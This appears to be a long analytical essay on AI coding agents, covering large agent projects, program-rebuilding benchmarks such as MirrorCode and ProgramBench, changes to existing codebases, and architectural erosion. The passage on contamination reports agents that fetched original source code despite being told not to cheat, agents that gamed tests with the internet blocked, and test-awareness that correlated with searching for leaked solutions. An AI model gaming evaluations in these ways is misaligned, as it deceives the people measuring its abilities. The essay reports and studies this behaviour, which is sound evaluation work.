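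Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* (2026) reports that people wrote only one line of Lean during the run, the statement of the theorem, and occasionally commented on priorities or offered encouragement. But the agents followed a published exposition of Wiles's argument, built on Lean's community library, and adapted 106 files from earlier human projects. The agents were also poor at predicting their own progress. On the fifth morning, their shared plan still allowed one to three weeks for the rest of a major component, which they finished that evening.

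This is the strongest evidence so far that agents can keep a very large, highly interconnected project consistent. The 29,511 theorems depend on one another in long chains, so a single false one would invalidate the proofs of all those that rely on it. But Lean makes these dependencies unusually safe, because a theorem's statement fixes exactly what other theorems may assume. An agent can replace a clumsy proof with a better one without affecting anything else. Ordinary software has few boundaries that strict. For example, a change to the bicycle shop's reservation system can alter the bills in ways that aren't described in any written interface.

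A Lean proof can also be correct without being elegant. The proof is more than five times the size of Lean's community library but takes nearly 20 times as long to compile, according to Buzzard. Anthropic acknowledges that the proof isn't yet in a form the library's maintainers would accept.

### How much does one success prove?

A success proves that a task is possible, which is valuable when informed people doubted it. Carlini, for example, had not expected agents to come anywhere near building such a compiler so early in 2026.

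It is much weaker evidence about how often agents succeed, especially because companies announce their successes more readily than their failures. If twenty teams each try something with a 10% chance of working, there is an 88% chance that at least one will succeed. Anthropic deserves some credit for describing the failed attempts at Fermat.

Carlini gave the compiler project to the whole Claude 4 series. The early Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real program, and Opus 4.6 produced one that could compile Linux. Repeating the task across models gives decent evidence of progress, even without a success rate, although Carlini may also have become better at running the project.

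It's also hard to tell how much the people contributed. Someone who writes no code can still contribute a great deal, since one good test can save agents days of work. When all 16 agents got stuck on the kernel, Carlini solved the problem by using GCC, and nobody knows whether the agents would eventually have thought of that themselves. Carlini didn't report how many hours went into the tests, so the amount of human effort is uncertain too.

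Researchers could measure how much human-designed tests help by giving the same model the same goal with and without them. The Fermat project comes closest to this comparison, because agents failed without Prove2Me and succeeded with it. But Prove2Me changed several things at once, and about 7% of the final proof, excluding boilerplate, came from the failed attempts.

Estimating a success rate takes many runs with no human intervention partway through. Benchmarks such as MirrorCode try to provide these runs. Repeating the compiler project twenty times at its original price would cost about $400,000. If all twenty runs succeeded, that would rule out a success rate below about 86% with 95% confidence.

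## What do tests that ask for a whole program show?

Two benchmarks from 2026 require an agent to rebuild a working program from scratch. Unlike the celebrated single builds, they give success rates, but these depend heavily on the rules of the test. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% on MirrorCode at launch, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. The same model fully rebuilt none of 200 programs on ProgramBench.

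### How a finished program becomes a test

In both benchmarks, the agent gets a copy of an open-source program that it can run but not read. This copy serves as an oracle, which the agent can run to see how the program should behave. The agent also gets some documentation, but no internet access. It writes its own version, and a scoring program checks whether that version behaves like the original, including on inputs the agent has never seen.

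*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) points out that earlier benchmarks settled more of the design in advance. In Commit0, the agent fills in the missing code of 54 Python libraries whose functions and classes already have names and places. In NL2Repo-Bench, the agent gets a plain-language description of the intended structure and must create the files and folders itself. The paper objects that such tests never show whether a model can decide what the parts of a program should be. MirrorCode and ProgramBench leave the architecture entirely to the agent. ProgramBench agents also choose the programming language, whereas MirrorCode's designers set it.

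### MirrorCode

Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief* (2026), announced the launch of MirrorCode, a benchmark Epoch AI developed with METR, in June 2026. The 25 target programs include Unix utilities, interpreters, bioinformatics tools, and programs for cryptography and compression. Each has hundreds to thousands of tests. Epoch AI took some from the original programs' test suites and from real-world data, and generated others with the help of language models. The agent's program must print exactly the same output as the original. On average, 34% of the tests are hidden, and the agent can run the visible ones any number of times. A target counts as solved only if the agent's program passes every test, including the hidden ones.

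Epoch AI tried to make the obvious ways of cheating useless. It scores each program on a separate system where the original is absent, so a program that secretly calls the original won't work. An agent that stores the right answers to the visible tests fails the hidden ones. Epoch AI also explicitly told agents to cheat, and none succeeded against the current scaffold.

MirrorCode's budgets are unusually large. According to Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, the benchmark's main page, many software benchmarks limit spending to around $1 to $10 even when the task would take a person weeks. A single run on one of the largest MirrorCode tasks cost $2,600 and lasted 19 days without human intervention. The simple scaffold gives one agent a command line, a text editor and a tool for running the visible tests. It periodically condenses the agent's history so a run can last longer than the model's limit on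 text would otherwise allow.

Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders, quotes the main results from the MirrorCode paper. At least one run scored perfectly on 17 of the 25 programs, and the best run passed over 99% of the tests on four more. Agents struggled most with ruff, which checks and tidies Python code, and also did badly on a mathematics package and a library for authenticating email. Leading models from a year earlier would have scored about 30% and could manage only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility.

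Opus 4.7 rebuilt pkl, a configuration language from Apple with 61,000 lines of code, so The Decoder's report that every model still failed on the most complex tasks is true only if "complex" doesn't mean "long". Line counts are a poor guide to how complex these tasks are. One of the targets, qsv_select, only selects and reorders the columns of a table, yet it is listed at 87,000 lines, presumably because the figure includes the much larger toolkit it belongs to.

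Clark thinks the results show more than programming skill. In Clark's view, if an agent can reproduce an unfamiliar program just by interacting with it, future agents might rebuild a good deal of human industry in the same way. That is a big leap, because very little outside computing can be studied as conveniently as a command-line program, which gives the agent a full answer within moments, at almost no cost, and as often as the agent likes.

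Epoch AI's leaderboard uses a harder set of programs than the paper does. It drops the smallest programs and keeps 15, each in two languages, generally Go and the much less common Ada. Each model makes three attempts at each of the 30 tasks, with up to ten billion tokens and seven days per attempt. Epoch AI warns that its scores aren't directly comparable with the paper's.

Fifteen programs are also too few to rank models with similar scores. If a model always solves half of the programs and never solves the other half, its score of 50% has a standard error of about 13 percentage points, and repeating each task doesn't reduce that error. A five-point lead is therefore weak evidence that a model would do better on other programs.

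MirrorCode may not remain useful for long. METR had wanted longer tasks for its time-horizon measurements. In a reply to *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, a critique of those measurements, a contributor to the project said that MirrorCode had turned out less representative than hoped. It also seemed to have become partly saturated while the team was still building it, meaning that models were already solving much of it.

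### Two weeks or seventeen?

In the best-known MirrorCode result, Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a program for handling evolutionary trees, in 14 hours for $251. Gotree has about 16,000 lines of Go and more than 40 commands. Epoch AI believes a human engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks to rebuild it.

At 40 hours a week, that range is 80 to 680 hours. The agent was somewhere between 6 and 49 times as fast as a person, and its computing cost was between 37 cents and about $3 for each hour of human work replaced. The agent looks very cheap at either end. But the range is a serious problem for placing the result on a scale of task length, because the top is 8.5 times the bottom, or about three doublings.

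Estimates of this kind are often that uncertain, so Epoch AI's wide range is more believable than a single number would have been. In *WeirdML Time Horizons*, several AI models guessed how long people would need to reach given scores on a machine-learning benchmark, and their guesses sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten. The author's own guesses for three of the tasks, made before seeing the models' answers, were 3 to 8 times lower than the models'. An estimator may not think of the shortcuts people can find on a job that lasts weeks.

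Even for a well-prepared project, the COCOMO formula gives about 50 person-months for 16,000 lines. That is more than ten times the top of Epoch AI's range, so the formula doesn't help to narrow the range. Part of the gap probably arises because the people who first write a program also have to work out what it should do, which somebody copying it can skip.

Gotree also does not show that Opus 4.7 has a time horizon of several weeks. Estimating a time horizon requires many tasks, and gotree is only one program, chosen because it can be copied.

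### How a program can pass 99.9% of its tests and fail

Nobody has solved gotree under the benchmark's strict rule. Epoch AI says in a footnote that the best versions passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests and failed on an unusual case in a little-used command for editing dates. It considers them near-perfect, which is fair. Gotree is presumably one of the four programs with a best score between 99% and 100%.

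Suppose the bicycle shop's owner grades a new billing program with 1,000 old bills. The program handles the free first hour, the hourly rate and the daily limit correctly. But one customer kept a bicycle overnight when the clocks went back, and the new program leaves out the extra hour that the old one charged for. The new program gets 99.9% of the bills right. Under all-or-nothing scoring it gets zero, the same as a program that gets every bill wrong.

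The percentage of tests passed can also mislead. If the one failed bill had been the only refund in the pile, a program that scored 99.9% might be unable to give refunds at all. Yang and colleagues defend their strict scoring on these grounds, arguing that a single failed test can reveal a fundamental flaw and that the share of tests passed doesn't reliably match the share of the program that works.

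Strict scoring also makes success depend on the number of tests. If a program has a 99.9% chance of passing each test, independently of the others, its chance of passing all n tests is 0.999^n.

| Test suite | Number of tests | Chance of passing them all |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest in ProgramBench | 224 | 80% |
| Median in ProgramBench | 770 | 46% |
| gotree in MirrorCode | 2,001 | 14% |
| Largest in ProgramBench | 14,645 | about 1 in 2.3 million |

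Failures aren't independent, because one bug often breaks many tests, so the true chances for large suites are better than this. Still, two programs of equal quality can get opposite results because one faced more tests. If bigger programs also have more tests, strict scoring will exaggerate how much harder they are to rebuild.

### ProgramBench and its zero

Yang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, published ProgramBench in May 2026. They collected 200 programs, from small command-line tools to the video software FFmpeg, the database SQLite and the PHP interpreter. The median program has 8,635 lines of code and the largest has about 2.7 million. An AI agent explored each original program, its source code and its existing tests, then wrote new tests meant to run as much of the code as possible. The agents being evaluated, which have to build the programs, see none of the 248,853 tests.

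None of the nine models tested fully solved a single task. Opus 4.7 did best, passing at least 95% of the tests on six programs, or 3% of the tasks. Four of the nine were small, cheap models, and the other five were larger ones, including Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The size of the programs can't explain this. The median target is about half as long as gotree, and the shortest has 212 lines. A model that passes all but one of the tests for gotree should be able to write a 212-line program.

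Many of the agents' runs didn't resemble a long software project. OpenAI's GPT 5.4 ran a median of 17 commands per task and typically wrote nearly all of its code in one step. In about 40% of its runs, it never changed a file after creating it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran a median of 868 commands and went through many rounds of revision, but did no better than Opus 4.7, which used far fewer commands.

The programs that agents wrote were also much smaller than the originals. Among versions that passed at least 75% of their tests, the median length was 1,173 lines, compared with 3,068 for the programs they imitated. Most had one to three code files. Opus 4.7 wrote a median of 39 functions, while the originals had 133. The agents may have left out some of the unneeded code that people's programs accumulate, but they probably also left out features, because a version that passes 75% of its tests may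 lack a quarter of what the original does.

### Why do the two benchmarks disagree?

The budget is an obvious possible explanation. Opus 4.7 cost an average of $3.81 per ProgramBench task, and its gotree run cost 66 times as much. Yang and colleagues limited each run to 1,000 steps and six hours, far less than 19 days.

But the agents seldom came near those limits. They chose to stop in 98.1% of the 1,800 runs, while 1.9% ran out of time and a single run used up its steps. Yang and colleagues conclude that the limits did not artificially hold the models back, and a bigger allowance would indeed have changed little for an agent that had already decided it was finished. But more work might still have improved the programs, so the question is why the agents stopped so early.

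The visible tests are probably a large part of the answer. A MirrorCode agent can run about two thirds of the tests at any time and see which ones fail, so it knows when it hasn't finished and where to look next. A ProgramBench agent is given no tests. It can compare its program with the original on any input, but it has to invent the inputs, so it won't find mistakes in cases it never thinks of. Carlini's compiler project depended on the same kind of help as MirrorCode, since the agents always had failing tests to work on.

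ProgramBench's tests may also expect behaviour that the builder can't reasonably find out about, because the agent that wrote them read the source code, while the builder has only the running program and its documentation. Yang and colleagues reply that the builder can discover any behaviour a test expects by running the same command on the original. They checked all 200 tasks and found no tests that used a command or option missing from the documentation.

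That reply is weaker than it looks. Suppose the bicycle shop's old program charges nothing whenever the customer's surname is "Test". The agent could discover this by typing in that name, but it has no reason to. Somebody reading the source code would notice the rule at once and might write a test for it. That test would use only the ordinary billing command, so a search for undocumented commands would miss it. In a sample of 100 programs, the tests cover a median of 86% of the lines, which is thorough enough to reach unusual cases like this one. User documentation seldom describes such cases, particularly in old programs with hundreds of contributors.

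The scaffolds are a less likely cause. Both teams used a single agent with few tools. MirrorCode's scaffold also condenses long histories, which matters for runs lasting days, but most ProgramBench agents gave up long before their runs got that long. Yang and colleagues suggest using ProgramBench to test teams of agents, though they note that teams haven't consistently beaten single agents on earlier benchmarks.

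All-or-nothing scoring can't explain the disagreement by itself either, because both benchmarks use it. But it makes a lack of visible tests much more damaging. An agent that can see most of the tests can keep fixing its program until the last rare case works, while an agent without them may write a good program, miss three rare cases, and score zero.

Researchers could separate these explanations with a fairly inexpensive experiment. They could show ProgramBench agents two thirds of the tests, keep everything else the same, and count how many programs the agents solve. If the score rose sharply, the original zero would mostly reflect a shortage of feedback. If it stayed near zero, the tests or the difficulty of the programs would be the better explanation.

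Newer scores suggest that the zero was partly due to the strict threshold for counting a task as solved. About a week after launch, Lieret (2026), one of ProgramBench's creators, announced that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had solved the first task. It did so at two settings for how long the model reasons, writing the program in C at one and in Python at the other. Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, listed GPT-5.5 at 0.5% solved (one program) and 13.5% almost solved (27 programs that passed at least 95% of their tests). The previous best was six programs almost solved, so the leading score on this looser measure more than quadrupled while the number solved rose only from zero to one.

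Scores for some later models are harder to interpret. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Vals AI ran Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 with a setting that sends refused requests to the older Opus 4.8. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93% with this setting, but 56% when refusals counted as failures. A ProgramBench score from the same setting might partly reflect Opus 4.8's work, so it would be a poor measure of how much the newer model had improved.

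### Did the models remember the programs?

Contamination is a risk for both benchmarks. Every program in ProgramBench is open source, so models may have seen the code in training. Epoch AI says models have probably also seen the original code of MirrorCode's targets.

Epoch AI screened its target programs for signs that agents had memorised the code. Agents rebuilt several programs that showed no such signs and failed on some that did. Epoch AI takes this to mean that memorisation didn't dominate the results, though it can't rule out some contribution.

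The first half of that evidence is stronger, because if agents can rebuild programs they don't seem to remember, they must be doing a good deal of real work. The failures on remembered programs are weaker evidence because models are most likely to remember famous programs, which are often large and complicated. Memory could therefore have helped considerably without being enough. A screen for memorization may also miss a model that has learned a program's logic but can't repeat its text.

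Yang and colleagues also tried forbidding agents from using the original program's language, since an agent can't recite C code if it has to write in Go. Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6 did noticeably worse under this rule, as they would if they had been relying on memory. But all three GPT models improved by 4.2%, and the rest hardly changed. One possible reason is that models are bad at choosing a language. The rule pushed many of them towards Python, whose share of the runs rose from 36% to 51%, and some may write Python better than the languages they would otherwise have chosen. The result doesn't settle how much memory matters, but the drop for the Claude models is a reason to take the problem seriously.

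Agents can also look up a program instead of remembering it. When Yang and colleagues allowed internet access and told the agents not to cheat, a panel of nine AI judges flagged 36% of Sonnet 4.6's runs and 21% of Opus 4.6's, mostly for finding the original source code. These rates are rough, because the judges disagreed on 40 to 57% of the tasks for the stronger models. Blocking the internet is a sensible precaution, but it may not be enough. Snorkel AI (2026) notes that ProgramBench's team later described agents gaming the test even with the internet blocked. On Snorkel AI's own coding benchmark, Fable 5 showed signs of knowing it was being tested in 49% of trials, compared with 17% for Opus 4.8. Such awareness was correlated with looking for leaked solutions.

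### Does size itself make a program harder?

Agents tend to fail more often on larger programs. In ProgramBench, models consistently did better on small utilities, such as the file manager nnn and the search tool fzf, than on FFmpeg or PHP. The order of difficulty was broadly the same for every model. In February 2026, RepoMod-Bench, which tests agents on rewriting existing repositories, showed an even steeper decline with size, from high scores on small repositories to 15.3% on large ones.

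This fits Brooks's expectation that complexity grows faster than length because the parts of a program interact. But it isn't clean evidence, since FFmpeg differs from a file manager in much more than length. It handles many video and audio formats, each with its own complicated rules, which an agent would have to infer from examples. A larger program also has more edge cases for hidden tests to check. An agent could fail at FFmpeg because it couldn't keep a large program consistent, because it never discovered what one of the formats required, or because it stopped after an hour.

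Opus 4.7's success with pkl, at 61,000 lines, shows that length alone doesn't stop an agent that has a large budget and plenty of visible tests. To measure the effect of interdependence, researchers would need pairs of programs that match in length, number of tests and familiarity of subject, but differ greatly in how much their parts depend on each other. If agents given the same budget for both did much worse on the more interdependent programs, that would be good evidence that interdependence makes large projects hard for them, as it does for people.

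## Can agents make changes that fit into a large existing system?

Professional programmers mostly change existing software. *SWE-EVO* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that maintaining and extending old systems takes up to 80% of all software effort. This work depends on integration, which means making separately written parts work together as one system. Even an agent working alone has to do this, because its new code must fit with code that somebody else wrote years ago. Agents now fix most single bugs in such systems, but they complete far fewer large changes. The best agents finished 14% of the tasks on the hardest recent benchmark.

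### Information hiding

Engineers make integration easier by limiting how much each part of a program depends on the details of the others. The classic argument for this is *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (Parnas, 1972), which compares two designs for a small indexing program. The program takes lines of text, makes every rotation of each line by repeatedly moving the first word to the end, and lists all the rotations alphabetically. "Bicycle hire shop" would also appear as "hire shop bicycle" and "shop bicycle hire".

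The conventional design has one module, or part, for each step: reading the lines, rotating them, sorting them and printing them. All these modules work directly on shared tables in memory, so changing how the program stores its lines means changing every module. In the design Parnas preferred, one module stores the lines, and the other modules call it to get, for example, the third character of the second word of line five. They don't depend on how the lines are stored, so a programmer can change the storage method by rewriting a single module.

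Parnas called this principle information hiding. Each module hides a design decision that might change and reveals as little as possible through its interface, the part that other modules may use. Separate teams can also start work sooner, because they only need to agree on some functions rather than complicated shared tables. Parnas argued from an example program and didn't measure the benefit. A good programmer could write that program in a week or two, so it is far too small to test claims about large systems.

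An interface's description never covers everything its users rely on. Suppose the bicycle shop's reservation module has a function that returns all of a customer's hires for a given day. The shop has always recorded a hire when the bicycle comes back, so every hire has an end time, which the billing module uses to work out the charge. Then another programmer changes the system to record hires when they begin. The function still matches its description, but the billing module now receives hires with no end time.

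A longer description would prevent this mistake but not all similar ones. To prevent those too, it would have to cover speed, order, unusual inputs and what happens after an error, which would make it nearly as long as the code itself. Every extra guarantee also restricts what the module's owner can change later. Parnas admitted that the interface in his preferred design unnecessarily fixed the order of the rotations, which ruled out a version that produced them already sorted.

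### How integration fails between people

*Splitting the Organization and Integrating the Code* (Herbsleb and Grinter, 1999) describes a telecommunications product that Lucent Technologies was building in Britain and Germany. Integration was the hardest part of the project. The interface specifications left out message types, return types and assumptions about performance. Each group tested its code against simulators it had written to stand in for the other groups' components. These simulators contained the group's guesses about the missing details, so the code passed its tests, and the groups found their disagreements only when they connected the real components.

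Developers who noticed a gap often settled it informally, usually without writing the answer down. In one case, two developers agreed that one component would check all the data it sent to the other. The testers didn't know this, so they fed bad data to the receiving component and filed pointless bug reports. An agent could easily make the same mistake, since it can read every file in a repository and still miss an agreement that was never written down. An agent that writes its own stand-ins for other components can also repeat the simulator mistake.

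This was one project, and the 18 interviews can't show how common such failures are. *Proactive Detection of Collaboration Conflicts* (Brun, Holmes and colleagues, 2011) provides better numbers, drawn from 3,562 merges of developers' separate lines of work in nine open-source systems. In 16% of them, two people had changed the same text in different ways, so somebody had to resolve the conflict by hand.

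Some changes merge without a textual conflict but still break the program. This would happen to the bicycle shop's program if one programmer changed the reservation module while another was writing the billing module. Brun and colleagues were able to run test suites on the merged code of three of the systems, Git, Perl and the storage system Voldemort. Of the 1,428 merges in these systems without a textual conflict, 133 (about 9%) failed to build or failed a test. The share was 5% for Git, 16% for Voldemort and 34% for Perl. These failures made up a third of all the conflicts in the three systems, not counting any that the tests didn't cover.

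Agents seem to cope well with textual conflicts, which version control software reports automatically. Carlini's agents could resolve these, but late in the C compiler project their new features still kept breaking old ones, a kind of conflict that agents have to look for themselves.

### Four benchmarks set in existing systems

SWE-bench Verified, the best-known test of this work, consists of 500 real issues, such as bug reports, from Python projects. The agent gets an issue and the code as it stood at the time, and has to change the code to resolve the issue. *RoadmapBench* (Xu, Yang et al., 2026) reports that leading models were solving more than 80% of these issues by May 2026.

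Three newer benchmarks require much larger changes. For SWE-EVO, Le and colleagues made 48 tasks from version upgrades of seven Python projects. The agent receives the next version's release notes and any discussions they link to, and must make all the changes at once. Its code must pass the tests for the new behaviour and every test that passed before.

RoadmapBench has 115 tasks, each a version upgrade from one of 17 projects in five programming languages. Each task has about five targets, and the instructions give exact names, default values and error behaviour but no advice on implementation.

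*LoLBench* (Peng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collects 100 changes to 29 systems, including Python's main interpreter and Kubernetes, which manages programs across many machines. The systems average 2.4 million lines of code. For each change, the agent starts from a proposal of about 5,000 words that people wrote before the developers made the change. The proposal describes what the change should do and its broad design, but the agent mostly has to work out which parts of the system to alter.

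| Benchmark | Typical human solution | What the agent gets | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 25 lines in 2 files | One issue | Over 80% |
| SWE-EVO | 611 lines in 21 files (average) | Release notes and linked discussions | 40% |
| RoadmapBench | 3,700 lines in 51 files | About five exact targets | 39% |
| LoLBench | 2,774 lines in 39 files | A design proposal | 14% |

LoLBench has the lowest score, even though its median change is smaller than RoadmapBench's and its best model, Claude Opus 5, is newer than RoadmapBench's best, Claude Opus 4.7. The amount of code to change therefore doesn't explain the low score. However, LoLBench's systems are much larger and its instructions are much less exact.

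Both papers filtered their tasks, so the 14% doesn't estimate how often agents succeed at ordinary work. Peng and colleagues left out any change under 1,000 lines or ten files to select changes that cut across a system. Xu and colleagues kept a task only if stronger and weaker models got distinguishable scores on it, which removes any upgrade that every model can do. On the other hand, all these changes come from public projects, so contamination may have raised the scores.

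Peng and colleagues didn't have people attempt the tasks, so the 14% doesn't show that agents are worse than people either. Opus 5, running in Anthropic's Claude Code scaffold, used an average of 58 minutes of the six hours allowed per task. A good engineer who had never seen Python's interpreter would probably achieve very little in an hour. Peng and colleagues also didn't test Claude Fable 5 or any model released since September 2026, so today's best score is probably higher.

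### Is a large change harder than the sum of its parts?

The usually quoted SWE-EVO figures are for OpenAI's GPT-5, which solved 21% of the version upgrades but 65% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, a survey from August 2026, cites this gap as evidence that solving isolated issues doesn't show that an agent can control how its changes interact. The gap was slightly wider for the newer GPT-5.2, which solved 23% of the upgrades and 73% of the issues. GPT-5.4 solved 25% of the upgrades.

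That conclusion may be right, but the gap is weak evidence for it. If an upgrade consisted of four ordinary issues that didn't interact, an agent that solves 65% of single issues would complete it 18% of the time (0.65⁴), which is roughly the observed score. Many upgrades are bigger than that. The ones that no agent solved combined about 15 pull requests on average, compared with fewer than two for the easiest group.

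Xu and colleagues give partial credit for the individual targets within a task. Opus 4.7 earned 69% of the available credit and completed every target in 39% of tasks. If it had an independent 69% chance on each of five targets, it would complete all five only 16% of the time, so its failures cluster in particular tasks. The low rate of full completion can therefore be explained without assuming that combining targets makes each one harder. Combining them may still have that effect, because agents might score above 69% if they faced each target alone.

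Large changes also contain harder parts. Averaged across models, agents passed 64% of RoadmapBench's bug-fix targets but only 36% of the targets that called for a new component. The best way to test how the parts of a change interact would be to give agents the same upgrade whole and then in pieces. Le and colleagues suggest a version of SWE-EVO that gives agents one pull request at a time, though they note that this would be closer to repeated bug fixing.

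SWE-EVO's scores are also quite uncertain. With only 48 tasks, a score of 25% has a 95% confidence interval from 15% to 39%. Le and colleagues call GPT-5.4's 25% the best result, but their table lists Zhipu AI's GLM-4.7 at 40% in one scaffold and 4% in another. They also stopped every run after 100 steps. Opus 4.7 took an average of 140 turns on RoadmapBench, so that limit could have cut off many useful runs.

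### Do agents misread the request?

Le and colleagues used a language model to label each failed run with one main cause, and over 60% of GPT-5's failures were labelled "instruction following". They interpret this as difficulty understanding complicated release notes. But there was no label for failing to find the relevant code. If an agent made only twelve of fifteen requested changes because it never found where the other three belonged, the model might well have labelled that a failure to follow instructions. Nobody has checked the labels against human judgement.

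Peng and colleagues got a very different result. For Opus 5 in Claude Code, misunderstanding the proposal accounted for only 9% of the failures they could analyse. Failing to find the relevant code accounted for 31%, editing mistakes for 23% and poor checking for 17%. When a failure had several causes, they counted part of it towards each.

In their most informative experiment, they also gave agents a list of files and a description of the interfaces, both taken from the developers' own solution.

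| Agent | Solved with the proposal alone | Solved with the extra guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 in Claude Code | 14% | 34% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 3% | 25% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash in OpenCode | 1% | 17% |

Turning a proposal into a detailed design is therefore a large part of the difficulty. But the guidance both shows an agent where to work and settles design questions the agent might have got wrong, and the experiment doesn't separate these effects. Even with detailed instructions, the best agent still failed two thirds of the tasks.

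Xu and colleagues used a language model to classify 3,603 failed targets on RoadmapBench, where the instructions are exact from the start. For Claude Opus 4.6, 58% of the failures were code that built but behaved wrongly, mostly because of coding mistakes, misunderstandings or incorrectly connected parts. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro more often produced code that didn't build. Stronger models seem to get further before they fail.

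### Finding and reading the relevant code

Depending on the agent, the agents tested on LoLBench opened between 46% and 86% of the existing files that the developers had changed. Excluding one agent that often ran out of time, they edited only 37% to 65% of those files. Agents probably sometimes open the right file but fail to recognise that it needs to change.

These figures don't prove that poor searching causes the failures. An agent may have a valid design that needs different files, or may miss a file because it stopped early or misunderstood the proposal. When the developers' solution changes 39 files, almost any unfinished attempt will miss some of them. Peng and colleagues used fixed rules to detect missed code and a language model to detect misunderstandings, so the shares they report for these two causes aren't directly comparable.

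Reading code matters even when an agent wrote all of it. In *SWE-AGI*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had agents build 22 programs from official standards in MoonBit, a new programming language with little existing code to copy. Each program had to implement a fixed interface and needed roughly 1,000 to 10,000 lines. GPT-5.3-Codex solved all 14 easy and medium tasks and five of the eight hard ones, for a total of 19.

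Zhang and colleagues conclude that reading code, rather than writing it, becomes the main bottleneck as a program grows. For three of the four agents they tested on every task, reading made up a larger share of actions on the hard tasks than on the easy ones. The share rose from 35% to 50% for Claude Opus 4.6, but fell from 46% to 41% for GPT-5.3-Codex, the most successful agent.

An agent can spend a lot of time exploring code without exploration being what limits its success. Opus 4.7 solved the most RoadmapBench tasks and spent the smallest share of its actions on exploration, 35%, while two weaker models spent over half. This evidence fits the view that large programs require a lot of reading, but better agents need less of it to find what matters.

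### Do agents break what already worked?

LoLBench includes tests that passed before the change and should still pass afterwards, so an agent that changed nothing would pass them all. After Opus 5 had used Claude Code to work on the systems, only 73% of these tests still passed.

A single mistake that stops a system from building can fail thousands of tests at once, and projects with more tests count for more in the average. So the 27% could come from many small regressions or from a few badly broken systems. The difference would matter a great deal to a maintainer, because a system that doesn't build is obvious within minutes, while a feature that quietly stops working may reach users.

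Agents should be able to catch many regressions themselves by running a project's old tests, which are normally in the repository. When Peng and colleagues gave models the file list and interface descriptions, the share of old tests that still passed rose from 73% to 81% for Opus 5 and from 76% to 86% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but fell from 74% to 69% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. For at least the two stronger models, some of the regressions probably came from not knowing where the new code belonged.

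## Does code written by agents lose its structure as it grows?

Agents that extend a program over many steps tend to make it more repetitive and more complicated. It is less clear whether this makes their later work harder. In the experiments that test this most directly, agents do worse when the code they inherit has bugs or unfinished work, but researchers have not been able to show that untidiness does much harm. Those experiments use short sequences of small changes, so they reveal little about a program that agents have maintained for years.

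### Erosion and drift

*Foundations for the Study of Software Architecture* (Perry and Wolf, 1992) describes two ways a system can lose its structure. Architectural erosion comes from changes that violate the intended architecture, while architectural drift comes from changes that ignore the architecture and blur it without openly breaking its rules.

Suppose the bicycle shop's system has three parts. The website may use billing and reservations, billing may use reservations, and reservations may use neither of the others. The owner asks an agent to show an estimated price beside each reservation, and the agent writes code in reservations that calls billing. The feature works and every test passes, but the structure has eroded. Billing and reservations now depend on each other, so a programmer can no longer change reservations without thinking about billing.

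The owner then asks for a student discount. One agent writes the rule into the website, and a month later another agent writes a slightly different version into billing. Neither change creates a forbidden dependency, but the shop's pricing rules are no longer in one place, and whoever next changes the discount may miss one of the copies. This is drift, which Perry and Wolf thought also makes erosion more likely, because people easily violate an architecture that has become hard to see.

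### How human programs decay

In the 1970s, Meir Lehman and Laszlo Belady studied successive releases of Brooks's OS/360 operating system. Lehman's laws of software evolution grew out of this work. The first law holds that a program in real use must keep changing or become steadily less useful. The second holds that the program's complexity increases as it changes, unless somebody works to reduce it. People often leave out this condition when they quote the law, which makes decay sound inevitable.

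Parnas argued in *Software Aging* (1994) that programs decay when their owners don't adapt them to new needs, and when people who don't understand the original design keep changing them. After each change of the second kind, a maintainer has to know both the original rule and the exception to it. Agents seem quite likely to cause this second kind of decay, since many start every session with no memory of why the program is written the way it is.

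The best-known measurements come from *Does Code Decay?* (2001), in which Eick, Graves and colleagues analysed more than fifteen years of changes to the software of a telephone switching system. They counted code as decayed if it had become harder to change than it should be. Over time, a single change became more likely to touch several files, which suggests that the modules were keeping separate concerns apart less well. The researchers found their evidence mixed but persuasive overall, and the system's developers agreed with it, though the study covered only one system at one company.

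Later researchers have not agreed on what decay means. *Understanding Software Architecture Erosion* (2021), a literature survey, defines erosion as divergence between the intended and the implemented architecture. It also found the phenomenon under names such as "design decay", "code decay" and "modular deterioration", some of which refer to different levels of a program. Two studies of "erosion" may therefore have measured different things.

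### Measuring structure

Measuring erosion directly requires knowing the intended architecture, which some projects write down. *ContextCov* (2026) uses the example of VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, whose instructions for agents include rules about layers. An agent that needs a function for handling file paths might put it next to the code that calls it, although under the rules such functions belong in the foundation layer. ContextCov turns rules like these into automatic checks, much as Lopopolo's team did at OpenAI.

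Researchers who study thousands of open-source projects rarely have such rules. *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption* (2026) therefore counts architectural smells, which are suspicious patterns in a program's dependencies:

- packages that depend on each other in a loop
- packages that depend on less stable ones
- components that use many others and that many others use
- components with too many responsibilities

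A search for these patterns could catch the loop between billing and reservations, but it would miss the two copies of the student discount.

A count of code smells can be misleading when agents add a lot of code. If a program of 10,000 lines has ten smells and an agent adds another 10,000 lines with five more, the number of smells rises by half, but the number per thousand lines falls from 1 to 0.75.

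Most studies of agents use measures less directly related to architecture, such as repeated code, the complexity of individual functions, or warnings from a static analyser, a program that looks for suspicious code without running it. Code can score well on these measures and still break the rules about which parts may depend on which. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) covers 302,600 AI-written commits in 6,299 repositories and leaves architectural problems to future work.

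### What happens when agents keep extending a program?

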